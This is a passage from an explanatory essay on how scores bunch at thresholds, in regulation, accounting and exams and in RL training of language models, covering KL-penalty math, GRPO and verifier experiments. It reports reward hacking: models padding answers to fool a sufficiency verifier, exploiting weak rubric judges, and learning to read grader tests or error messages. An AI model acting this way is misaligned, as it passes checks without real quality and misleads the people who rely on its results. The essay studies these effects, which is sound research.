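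*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) uses the bunching method to measure how much weight this added. The 2014 working paper gives the detailed estimates, from official records of all new vehicles on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013. Under the old schedule, there were 3.75 times as many car versions at 1,520 kg as the smooth curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg. The records group weights into 10 kg bins, and the excess was in the single bin at each step.

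In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with more and narrower steps, and the pile-ups moved to the new steps, with 2.7 times as many versions as expected at 1,540 kg and 4.1 times as many at 1,660 kg. This suggests that engineering convenience alone does not explain the earlier pile-up at 1,520 kg. The government also began using the same steps to subsidise individual models that met the new standard, so the later pile-ups may reflect either incentive.

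Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers added weight to about 10% of vehicles, by 110 kg on average. The average is less certain than the pile-up itself. The data show no obvious gaps below the steps, probably because the extra cars came in small numbers from all across the step below, which was usually 250 kg wide under the old schedule. Ito and Sallee had to assume how the missing cars were spread over that range, and the two assumptions they tried gave broadly similar results. They also assumed that no car moved up by more than one step, which probably makes their estimate too low.

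These cars actually became heavier, whereas the Regents students only appeared to know more. The added weight undermined the rule's purpose, because heavier cars burn more fuel. It also made the cars more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee estimate that this extra danger costs roughly $1 billion a year, which corresponds to about 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars. Their rough calculation relies on American estimates of how a car's weight affects the risk of a death.

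Nvidia similarly adapted its chips for China to US export limits. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to export chips to China if they reached both a set level of computing performance and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering a Chinese version, the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The company said publicly that the A800 met the government's test and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. It later modified its faster H100 in the same way to make the H800 for China.

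Nvidia said it built the product to meet the test, so we hardly need a cluster of chips near the threshold to establish that it was designing around the rule. The data could not show such a cluster anyway, since there is no distribution of chips to fit a curve to, and 400 is not especially close to the threshold of 600. Nvidia reduced speed on only one of the two measures because the rule covered only chips that reached both.

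The department closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange condition, so that high computing performance alone triggered the licence requirement. It also added limits based on performance relative to chip area, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a reported performance score of 2,368 on the department's scale, little more than 1% below the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence.

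The limits were a proxy for the government's actual concern, China's ability to develop advanced AI. Slower data exchange makes it harder to train a large model on many chips at once, so the A800 and H800 were in fact less suited to that work. But engineers could work around much of the handicap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### Thresholds that nobody enforces

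Investors and lenders treat a small loss very differently from a small profit, even though no regulator penalizes a company for a small loss, and managers know this when they prepare the accounts. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few American companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits. They found the same pattern around the previous year's earnings, with unusually few small decreases and unusually many small increases. They estimated that 30 to 44% of companies that would have had a small loss adjusted their earnings to report a profit.

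A manager can change reported earnings by revising an estimate, such as how many customers will fail to pay their bills, or by changing what the company does. Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* found signs of the second method among companies with small annual profits. For example, a factory that makes more goods than it can sell spreads its fixed costs over more units. This lowers the cost of each unit sold and raises the current year's profit, while the unsold goods pile up in a warehouse. Roychowdhury's test results fit earnings management better than the alternative explanation that these companies were responding sensibly to business conditions. In that case, the company's operations change along with its reported profit, but the company may well be worse off.

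It is less clear how much of the pile-up comes from either kind of change. Researchers have tried to confirm that companies reach small profits mainly by boosting accounting estimates, but the results have been inconclusive. In 2005, Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton raised the more basic objection that the calculation itself can create the appearance of a gap.

Burgstahler and Dichev divided each company's earnings by its market value so that they could compare large and small companies. This division can leave too few companies just below zero even if none of them manipulated their earnings. Suppose one company earns 5 cents per share and its shares cost $20, while another loses 5 cents per share and its shares cost $5. Both are 5 cents from zero, but after the division the first has a profit of 0.25% of its market value and the second a loss of 1%. If companies with small losses generally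 have cheaper shares than companies with small profits, the division pushes the losses further from zero than the profits.

Sample selection can have the same effect. The calculation needs a share price from the start of the year, so companies without one drop out. If those companies have small losses more often than small profits, their absence deepens the gap. The researcher's selection would cause this effect, rather than anything the companies did, and more observations would not remove it.

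Several researchers have tested whether the effects of scaling and selection are large enough to explain the shortage of small losses. Jorgensen, Lee and Rock (2014) examined earnings per share as companies reported them, without dividing by the share price, and still found a discontinuity at zero. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) examined both effects directly and concluded that they do not explain the pattern. Jacob and Jorgensen (2007) compared companies' earnings for the official financial year with their earnings for other twelve-month periods, and found that the shortage of small losses was a feature of the official year. Scaling should distort all these periods in much the same way, but managers have a special reason to care about the one they publish as the annual result.

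This last comparison seems to me the most persuasive, because it keeps the companies and the arithmetic the same and mainly changes whether anyone is looking. Durtschi and Easton's objection still matters for the size of the effect. If scaling can move companies towards or away from zero, the 30 to 44% estimate depends on a smooth curve whose shape partly reflects share prices. The objection also applies to any other score that a researcher divides or filters before plotting. A gap at a cutoff should also appear in the original scores before a researcher attributes it to the people who produced them.

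Marathon runners face even less outside pressure, but Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014) found in *Reference-Dependent Preferences* that their finishing times pile up at round numbers such as four hours. The published version uses 9,789,093 finishing times. Runners can see the time on their watches, and Allen and colleagues found evidence that they both plan their pace and speed up near the end. They could not explain the pattern by official rewards such as qualifying for the Boston Marathon, by the influence of other runners, or by race organisers' pacesetters.

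They attribute it to *reference dependence*, the tendency to judge a result as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. If that point is four hours, 4:01 feels like a loss and 3:59 like a gain, although the difference in fitness is negligible. A runner who would otherwise finish in 4:01 then has a reason to push harder, while one on course for 3:50 doesn't. Several versions of this theory produce the observed shape, so we can't tell from the finishing times which is right.

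These results are hard to fake because they are timed. A runner who speeds up to finish in 3:59 has run a faster race, so the score and the performance improved together. The pile-up also shows that results can cluster at a threshold no evaluator set. Results may therefore cluster at a round number because the people producing them like round numbers, even when an evaluator uses the same number as a cutoff.

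### People who stay where they are

None of these field cases shows an empty range just below the cutoff, and neither did Pakistan's tax brackets. That range would be empty in the simple model, where a candidate weighs effort against a pass and everyone close enough to the cutoff moves past it. New York's teachers left about 56% of near-miss scores unchanged between 2004 and 2010. Burgstahler and Dichev estimate that 56 to 70% of companies heading for a small loss reported one.

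Some of these people can't move, or can do so only with great effort or risk. A runner already at her limit in the last mile can't speed up. An English teacher needs to change two essay marks to raise a paper from 60 to a pass, but only one to raise it from 61. Changing multiple-choice answers is riskier for a teacher than marking an essay generously, and teachers raised fewer marks in subjects where multiple choice counted for more. Others may not move because of inattention, which Kleven and Waseem counted among the taxpayers' obstacles.

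Larger official rewards did not make New York's teachers more likely to raise scores that fell just short of passing. In a randomised experiment that paid schools bonuses partly for Regents results, teachers in the bonus schools raised 41.3% of these near misses, compared with 44.2% in the other schools. Teachers had also raised about 60% of near misses in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city governments began to judge schools by these results. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. They infer this by ruling out other explanations, because the data do not identify individual markers or record their reasons.

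Within the same school, teachers were more likely to help near-miss students with good behaviour records. Across the city, they raised a smaller share of near-miss scores for Black and Hispanic students than for others.

The school mattered even more. Teachers raised 24% of near misses at a school near the bottom of the range and 56% at one near the top. Dee and colleagues traced part of this difference to particular groups of teachers by comparing each school's subjects in 2004–06 and 2007–09. Where all the teachers of a subject stayed, a gap of 10 percentage points between two schools in the first period was followed by a gap of about 9 points in the second. Where all of them had left, the gap almost vanished, although the pass marks and the marking rules were the same.

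## What theory says training does with a pass mark

New York's teachers knew the pass mark and could look up how many points an exam needed to pass. A system in training may receive only a one or a zero for each output, which doesn't show where the cutoff is. Its scores can still end up just past the cutoff, and the mathematics of training predicts when they will.

### Learning from ones and zeros

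Suppose a language model writes essays marked out of 100 and trains on a pass-mark reward with the cutoff at 70. Raising an essay from 50 to 51 doesn't change its reward, and neither does raising it from 71 to 90. The reward is flat except for a jump at 70, so it gives no direction for improving a particular essay.

Policy-gradient training avoids this problem by changing how likely each essay is, rather than the essay itself. If the model produces essays worth 60, 71 and 90, the update raises the probability of the 71 and the 90 without distinguishing between them. Probabilities have to add up to one, so essays like the 60 become rarer.

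The average reward over many essays does have a slope. Suppose the pass mark is 70, the marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and training can only move the mean. Moving the mean from 50 to 51 raises the pass rate by 0.6 percentage points. Moving it from 70 to 71 adds 4 points, and moving it from 90 to 91 adds only 0.5. The pressure to improve is strongest around the pass mark and fades on both sides.

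Training also needs some attempts to pass. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, under several common methods, a task contributes no gradient if every attempt at it fails. If the model's mean score is 50 and the pass mark is 90, about one essay in 32,000 passes, so the software will rarely have anything to reinforce.

### Why passing outputs keep their proportions

A pass-mark reward alone doesn't determine where a model's scores will end up. If the pass mark is 70, a model that always scores 70 and one that always scores 100 both earn the maximum reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a degeneracy because infinitely many policies are equally good under the reward.

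A KL penalty breaks the tie by favouring policies close to the starting model. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the starting probability of output $y$, $\pi(y)$ for its new probability, $r(y)$ for its reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. Training then aims to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one output to another. The move gains the reward of the second output and loses that of the first, and it also changes the penalty. At the optimum no such move can help, which requires the quantity

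$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

to be the same for every output. Solving for the new probability gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well.

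With a pass-mark reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1 for every output that fails and $e^{1/\beta}$ for every output that passes. A $\beta$ of 0.145 multiplies the probability of passing outputs by about 1,000 relative to failing ones. Suppose the model could write only three essays, scoring 60, 71 and 90, and started with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. Multiplying the probabilities of the two passing essays by 1,000 and rescaling all three gives 1%, 79% and 20%. The essay scoring 71 is four times as likely as the one scoring 90 both before and after training.

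Now let the model's marks start out on a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Only 2.3% of its essays reach 70. After training, the pass rate is

$$\frac{1000\times 0.0228}{1000\times 0.0228+0.9772}\approx 96\%.$$

About 73% of the passing essays score between 70 and 75. The same was true of the few essays that passed before training, because a bell curve falls steeply that far from its mean. Training made narrow passes common because most of the passes it could reinforce were narrow, which can happen without any part of the model representing the number 70.

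The clustering depends on the pass mark being hard to reach. The second column below shows the same training applied to a model that starts with a mean of 75.

| | Starting mean 50 | Starting mean 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate before training | 2.3% | 69% |
| Pass rate after training | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Average mark of passing essays | 74 | 80 |
| Passing essays between 70 and 75 | 73% | 28% |

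The stronger model's marks do not cluster noticeably near 70. The same reward and pass mark can therefore produce an obvious cluster in a weak model's marks but not in a strong model's, so the absence of a cluster is weak evidence about how developers trained a capable system.

The cluster also has a different shape from the one theory predicts for people. In theory, candidates who control their marks and weigh effort against a pass never score just below 70, and many score exactly 70. In the trained model with a starting mean of 50, every failing mark becomes about 24 times rarer, whether it is a 40 or a 69. Passing marks become gradually less common above 70, and only about 21% of them fall between 70 and 71. McCrary's test would find a jump at the cutoff in both cases, but the model's pattern of missing marks resembles the one left by unlimited resits.

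Dymetman shows that as the KL penalty weakens, the optimum approaches the starting model with its failures removed. In that limit, the comparison with resits is exact. Letting the original model write thousands of essays and discarding those below 70 would produce the same distribution without training. The passing marks would therefore be distributed identically under both methods, and a reader could distinguish the methods only by seeing the essays before filtering.

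*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives another interpretation of the formula, in which the starting model is a prior belief about the output and the reward is evidence that updates it. With a pass-mark reward, the only evidence is that the essay passed. This rules out, or nearly rules out, marks below 70, but it doesn't change how likely the passing marks are relative to each other.

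#### When training falls short of the optimum

The formula assumes that training can set the probability of every output separately. A real model's parameters affect many outputs at once, and the model may be unable to represent the starting model with its failures removed. Dymetman argues that, in that case, training with a weak KL penalty tends to concentrate the model on a handful of passing outputs, because learning to repeat one successful answer is much easier than learning to produce all of them in the right proportions.

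He illustrates this with a toy model that generates sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, as 9 of the 27 do. Each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it, so the model can't match the last symbol directly to the first. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on three of the nine passing sequences, and at 0.1 it put 97% on one. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. He also saw collapse at small $\beta$ in a version of the model that could represent the ideal solution.

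An essay model that collapsed in this way might score 71 every time, or 88 every time. In the first example above, a random passing essay from the starting model has a 73% chance of scoring between 70 and 75, so a spike near the pass mark is more likely. But training favours whichever passing essay is easiest to produce reliably, and that could be a good one. The theory predicts the cluster in the ideal case, but experiments must determine its exact shape in a real model.

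### What other rewards do

Developers use several reward shapes besides a pass mark, and each creates training pressure in a different part of the score range. In this table, the cutoff is 70 for every reward that has one.

| Reward | What it pays for | Where scores tend to go |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 1 from 70 up, 0 below | Passing scores keep their starting proportions, so they cluster near 70 if 70 was hard to reach |
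| Linear score | Every mark earns the same | All scores move up, and nothing special happens at 70 |
| Hinge loss | Every mark short of 70 costs the same, and marks past 70 earn nothing | Passing scores keep their starting proportions, with more near misses than a pass mark leaves |
| Logistic loss | Each further mark earns less, but always something | Without a KL penalty, scores keep rising past 70, ever more slowly |
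| Pass mark plus a cost | 1 for a pass, minus a charge for length or effort | Close to 70, even if the model could score far higher |
| Limit enforced by a Lagrange multiplier | Task reward, minus a charge that rises while the average exceeds the limit | The average settles at the limit if it would otherwise exceed it |

A linear reward with a KL penalty moves the bell curve up without changing its shape. For the model that starts at 50, a linear reward strong enough to produce the same 96% pass rate moves the mean to about 87. Only 7% of the passing essays then lie between 70 and 75, compared with 73% for the pass-mark reward. The linear reward also moves the model about twice as far from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 7.0 instead of 3.5. Dymetman shows that the pass-mark optimum, which here produces mostly narrow passes, is the closest policy to the starting model among all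 those with the same pass rate.

A hinge loss has no jump at the cutoff but stays flat beyond it. An essay worth 69 loses only slightly more than one worth 70, so near misses remain common. A researcher who tested for a jump at 70 would find none, even though training had pushed up marks below 70 and left those above it alone.

The hinge and logistic losses come from training classifiers, programs that sort examples into groups. For a classifier, the margin is how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary between groups. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied the logistic loss in cases where a straight boundary can sort every training example correctly. Many such boundaries usually exist, and they proved that training keeps adjusting the boundary after the last error has gone, slowly approaching the one with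 the widest margin. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that this holds for the logistic loss but not for losses that fall towards zero too slowly on the correct side. If a system's only feedback on a correct answer is "correct", that feedback does not favour a wider margin, so the result that more training widens the margin can't be assumed to apply.

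#### Adding a cost

Developers often penalize long answers because every word takes computing time. If better essays take more words, this penalty also discourages high marks. Suppose the developer deducts 0.02 from the reward for each mark above 50. For the model that starts at 75, the share of passing essays that score between 70 and 75 doubles from 28% to 56%, while the pass rate stays above 99%. As the KL penalty weakens, the best policy approaches scoring exactly 70 every time. A candidate who knew the cutoff and disliked revising would also aim for 70, but training can produce this result in a model that knows nothing about the cutoff.

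The same deduction cuts the pass rate from 96% to 57% for the model that starts at 50. Its essays have to improve so much to reach 70 that the deduction cancels much of the reward for passing, as it does for candidates who are too far below the pass mark to bother revising.

#### A limit with an adjustable charge

A fixed charge is hard to set, because too little has no effect and too much ruins the answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the training software adjust it. The developer chooses a budget $B$ for the average length of an answer, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). After each batch of answers with average length $\bar L$, the software changes the charge $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, by

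$$\eta\left(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps and $\lambda$ can't fall below zero. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an average of 2,400 raises the charge by $0.2\eta$, and an average of 1,800 lowers it by $0.1\eta$. The charge stops changing only when the average is exactly 2,000 or when the charge has reached zero. A model that would otherwise write longer answers therefore ends up at the limit. One that writes short answers anyway pays nothing and stays below it.

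The limit applies to the average length, so individual answers needn't bunch near it. Half could be 1,000 tokens long and half 3,000, for an average of 2,000. A histogram of individual lengths can therefore look smooth at 2,000 even when the training software includes the limit.

Liu and colleagues penalize only tokens beyond the budget. When they used a linear penalty, which also rewards answers for being under budget, the model soon produced extremely short and useless text. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-sided penalty for the same reason. Liu and colleagues also cap the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, because a large enough penalty would give a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long correct one.

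Some developers instead set the limit on quality. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) describes training that keeps shortening a model's answers as long as its performance stays above a chosen level. If shortening the answers eventually makes them less accurate, the model's accuracy will fall to that level and stay there. Someone who saw only the accuracy might suspect the model of doing the minimum, even though the developer designed the training to produce this result.

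A target can also protect against Goodhart's law. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method by Moskovitz and colleagues for models trained against a learned grader. Beyond some score, further gains on the grader make the answers worse by a more trustworthy measure. The developers estimate this score in advance and use Lagrange multipliers to train the model up to it and no further, so the model's scores settle at that threshold.

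### What happens once every output passes

Many developers now train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model. For each task, the model produces a group of outputs. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly the update makes that output more or less likely.

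Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the advantages for a pass-mark reward. If a share $p$ of the outputs passes, they are

$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\ \text{for a pass},\qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\ \text{for a fail}.$$

When one output in ten passes, a pass gets an advantage of +3 and a fail gets −0.33. When nine in ten pass, a pass gets +0.33 and a fail gets −3, so training mainly works to eliminate the remaining failures. When all of them pass, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. A group of passing essays worth 71, 74, 88 and 95 therefore produces no reward signal, whereas a linear reward would still favour the 95.

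Groups often contain only passes well before the model is perfect. At a pass rate of 96%, this is true of about 71% of groups of eight. The model that starts with a 2.3% pass rate gets no pass in 83% of its groups, and those groups provide no training signal either. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no signal at the worst point of its own training. *DAPO* (2025), a training system built on GRPO, discards such groups and generates more until every task in the batch has both passes and failures. This saves computing time, but it doesn't reward improving an essay that already passes.

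When every output passes, a KL penalty still pulls the model back towards the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 maths problems that a small model had solved in all of 512 attempts or in none. The reward signal vanished on these problems, and the KL pull dominated the updates. If the starting model was worse, this pull lowers scores until failures reappear.

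The prediction that passing outputs keep their proportions also holds for an idealised version of GRPO with a KL penalty. Mroueh shows that each step multiplies the probabilities of all passing outputs by one factor and those of all failing outputs by another, and that the pass rate settles above its starting value. GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, which in practice widens the gap between a pass and a fail from 1 to at least 2. At the same $\beta$, this at least squares the factor by which passing outputs gain on failing ones, so it is at least a million instead of a thousand.

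### How training differs from choice

An exam candidate stops at the pass mark of 70 because each further mark takes time she would rather spend on something else. Training gives a model no such reason to stop unless the developer penalizes length or effort. The KL penalty plays the same mathematical role as the candidate's effort, but it lowers the reward for outputs the starting model was unlikely to produce, whatever their quality. If the starting model was more likely to write excellent essays than mediocre ones, the penalty would keep the trained model's marks well above 70.

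The candidate also has to know or guess the cutoff. If she believes it is 80, she prepares for 80, even if the real pass mark is 70. Training, however, depends on the cutoff the verifier actually applies. If a model's instructions wrongly gave the pass mark as 80, training would still reward it for scoring 70, and its marks would drift towards whatever passes, unless it had already learned to follow the stated number.

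#### Margins without planning

A person who can't control her score exactly aims above the cutoff to allow for bad luck. Training produces a similar margin without any planning if it acts on habits whose results vary. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) models these habits as several strategies that a system uses on many tasks. In the model, training multiplies the probability of each strategy by $e^{\tau f}$, where $f$ is the strategy's average pass rate and $\tau$ grows as training continues. The formula is exact for natural policy gradient, an idealised training method, and Liu reports that GRPO stays close to it.

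Suppose three ways of writing essays give average marks of 71, 80 and 90, each with a standard deviation of 5. They pass 58%, 98% and almost 100% of the time. If training made a strategy that always passes 1,000 times more likely relative to one that never passes, it would make the 80 strategy about 16 times more likely relative to the 71 strategy. It would make the 90 strategy only 17% more likely relative to the 80 strategy. Training therefore widens the margin above the pass mark until failures are rare, then has little further effect on it, so noisier outputs lead to a wider margin.

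The prediction therefore depends heavily on how finely training can control the score. If training can adjust each output separately, passing marks cluster near 70 when 70 is hard to reach. If it can only choose among noisy habits, the average mark is clearly above 70, and the marks spread smoothly across the cutoff. New York's English teachers showed a similar effect when they could raise marks only in steps of four.

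#### Following a cutoff that moves

People can respond to a new cutoff as soon as they hear about it, if they have time to prepare, but the essay model needs further training. If the developer raises the verifier's cutoff from 70 to 80, the model that started at 50 will keep producing the same essays, and 94% of them will now fail. Further training can reinforce the 6% that pass, so the model's marks will rise over many updates. If the developer had set the cutoff at 80 from the beginning, only about one essay in 740 would have passed at first.

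Lowering the cutoff to 60 separates the two even more clearly. A candidate who dislikes revising would immediately revise less. Nearly all of the trained model's essays already pass the new cutoff, so the reward would barely change its behavior. Without a KL penalty or a penalty for effort, its marks could stay in the low seventies indefinitely, just above the old cutoff. With a KL penalty they would drift down, since essays in the sixties are closer to what the starting model wrote.

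### Testing whether a system is aiming

An experimenter could test for these differences by taking a trained model whose marks cluster just past 70 and telling it in its instructions that the pass mark is now 80, changing nothing else. She does no further training, so the parameters stay fixed, and she looks at every essay the model writes, so selection can't affect the result. If the cluster came only from training or selection, the marks should stay where they were. If the marks move to just past 80, the model is using the stated cutoff to decide what to write.

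A single rise in marks isn't enough to establish this, because telling a model that the exam has become harder may simply lead it to write longer or more careful essays, which would raise its marks whatever pass mark was announced. The experimenter should therefore also announce a pass mark of 60. If the marks then fall to just past 60, general encouragement is a much less plausible explanation. Trying several cutoffs is better still, because a model that aims for the cutoff should get marks that change by about as much as the cutoff does, as far as its ability allows.

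She should also use the same numbers in a different role, for example by saying that the exam lasts 80 minutes. Language models can respond to a number in their instructions without treating it as a threshold. If the marks rise to 80 here too, the original result doesn't show that the model treated 80 as a pass mark.

Marks that don't move are weaker evidence. The model may be unable to write an essay worth 80, or unable to control its marks closely enough for a change to show. It may also ignore the instructions because it inferred from training that the real cutoff is 70. To test for an inferred cutoff, an experimenter has to change the information from which the model could have inferred it. For example, she can keep a set of earlier essays the same and change only which of them passed. If the model's marks follow the new cutoff, it has inferred one that nobody stated.

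#### A system that learns to look for the rule

Training and aiming are harder to separate in a model that has trained on many tasks with different rules. Suppose half of its writing tasks require at least 1,000 words, the other half allow at most 500, and the instructions always give the limit. No fixed length can pass more than half of the tasks, but a habit of finding the limit and writing to fit it might pass 95%. In Yinuo Liu's model, training of the same strength as before multiplies the probability of this habit relative to any fixed length by about 22. The rewards are still only ones and zeros, but they now reinforce looking for the limit.

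Looking up the pass mark is less useful when pass marks differ only in height. A model that can write an essay worth 95 every time will pass whether the mark is 60 or 90. Looking it up helps only if high scores require something that training penalizes, such as length, or if the model can't achieve them reliably. A length penalty can therefore teach a capable model to look for a pass mark it would otherwise have no use for.

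If the instructions don't state the rule for passing, training can reinforce guessing it. In programming tasks, for example, the grader's tests may be in a folder the model can open, or an error message may reveal which check failed. Training will make the model look for such clues more often if doing so leads to more passes. This habit can also carry over to a new task whose threshold the model has never encountered.

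Such a model would pass the moved-threshold test, because its outputs would follow a new stated limit immediately, even though it learned to follow stated limits through training alone. This counts as steering in the sense used here, because the model uses the threshold's location to shape its output. People similarly learn from years of exams to work out what the marker wants.

The test can still show how general the habit is. A model trained only with limits of 500 and 1,000 words may have learned two fixed lengths and a rule for choosing between them. If so, it will keep writing about 500 or 1,000 words when told that the limit is now 700. If it has learned to use the stated limit, it will stop just short of 700.

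## Training experiments with pass-mark rewards

In theory, a pass-mark reward stops improving outputs once they all pass. Researchers can test this by training a model against one check while tracking the outputs' underlying quality with a better measure not used in training. Quality may level off once the outputs pass, fall as the model finds easier ways to pass, or keep rising. Most of these experiments report averages, which are much better for distinguishing these outcomes than for detecting whether scores cluster just past a cutoff.

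### A check that was too easy

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can measure exactly how far a verifier is from the truth, which nobody can do for most tasks. The task uses *policy gates*, small programs that allow or block an action by a software agent. Each gate takes ten features of the situation as input, such as which tool the agent wants to use and what role the user has. There are 124,416 possible combinations of these features, few enough for a program to work out which features determined each decision.

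The model, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, has to state the gate's decision and cite the features behind it. Its true score combines precision $P$, the share of the cited features that mattered, and recall $R$, the share of the needed features that it cited:

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If three features determined the decision, an answer that cites exactly those three gets a score of 1. An answer that also cites five irrelevant features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it gets 0.55. The program also deducts points for a wrong decision or an overlong answer.

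After initial training on examples, the model scored 0.731 on gates it had not trained on. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained copies of it with different verifiers for 150 steps each, while the exact program scored every output in the background. The table shows some of the results, with one figure for each run.

| Verifier | What it rewards | True score at the end | Steps without a learning signal |
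|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Citing the features that mattered and no others | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Outcome-only | Stating the right decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Outdated | The same as the exact verifier, but with one of the gate's rules missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |

With the exact verifier, the model kept improving, to an average of 0.871 over the two runs. The outcome-only verifier is a pass-mark reward because it ignores the cited reasons. It produced the run in which 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal, because almost from the start every output stated the right decision and all the outputs in a group earned the same reward.

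The true score in that run fell from 0.731 to 0.714. The drop is smaller than the measurement error and comes from a single run, so it doesn't show that the explanations got worse. In a repeat of the experiment on different software, one outcome-only run finished 0.094 below the run with the exact verifier. That gap includes the improvement the model missed as well as any quality it lost.

The model's explanations stopped improving and stayed roughly where the earlier training had left them. The pass mark applied only to the decision, so the explanations had no threshold to land just past. Arunkumar and colleagues report average scores for the explanations, not their distribution, but the outcome-only verifier created no incentive for those scores to cluster around any value.

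The outdated verifier often gave the wrong amount of reward, but it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the model improved about as much as it did with the exact verifier. An inaccurate check can therefore still help a model improve, as long as it distinguishes good outputs from better ones.

Developers can also keep a pass-mark reward useful by making the task harder. For one stage of training, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*) used 400 kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty. They started each kind at a level where the model passed about half the time. The software raised the difficulty when more than 70% of a group of answers passed and lowered it when none did. Under such a scheme, the pass rate can stay in the middle while the model improves, so a steady pass rate doesn't show that improvement has stopped.

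### Passing without the quality

Arunkumar and colleagues' sufficiency verifier gives full marks to an answer that cites eight features when only three matter, because those eight are enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its answers this way. By the end of training, it cited an average of 7.5 out of ten features in the first run and 8.6 in the second. In the first run, the verifier gave the model's answers on new gates an average score of 0.940, while their true score had fallen to 0.667.

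A model that exploits a check can far exceed what the check requires, because it isn't penalized for extra features and they make it less likely that a necessary one is missing. Similarly, an exam candidate who is unsure which facts the marker wants might write down everything she knows.

In all ten repeats on different software, the sufficiency verifier again left the model with a lower true score than the exact verifier did. The gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, much smaller than the 0.218 in the original runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller.

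Many developers now use rubrics for questions that have no single right answer. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, such as "mentions the main side effect". A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, so each one works like a small pass mark, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with such rubrics. In each subject, they trained it once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models then judged the answers by the same rubrics, but their judgments were not used in training.

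With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
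| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These shares overstate how often the verifiers were wrong overall. In a test on the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted only about 5% of all criteria. Criteria that have just switched from unmet to met are probably more often borderline, and verifiers make more mistakes on borderline cases.

The rise under the weak verifier is better evidence of exploitation than the level, though it could also happen if real improvements stopped while the verifier's mistakes continued. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, suggest that the answers of the model trained with the weak verifier got worse. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the model trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end.

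The verifier's most common mistake, at 33% of 53,447 cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. For example, a rubric might require an answer to name a drug and its dose, and the verifier would accept the drug alone. A model that omits the dose may be doing the minimum, or it may never have learned to give the dose because the verifier never penalized its absence. Mahmoud and colleagues record only whether an answer met each criterion, not how narrowly, so their results can't show whether answers clustered just past the minimum the verifier would accept.

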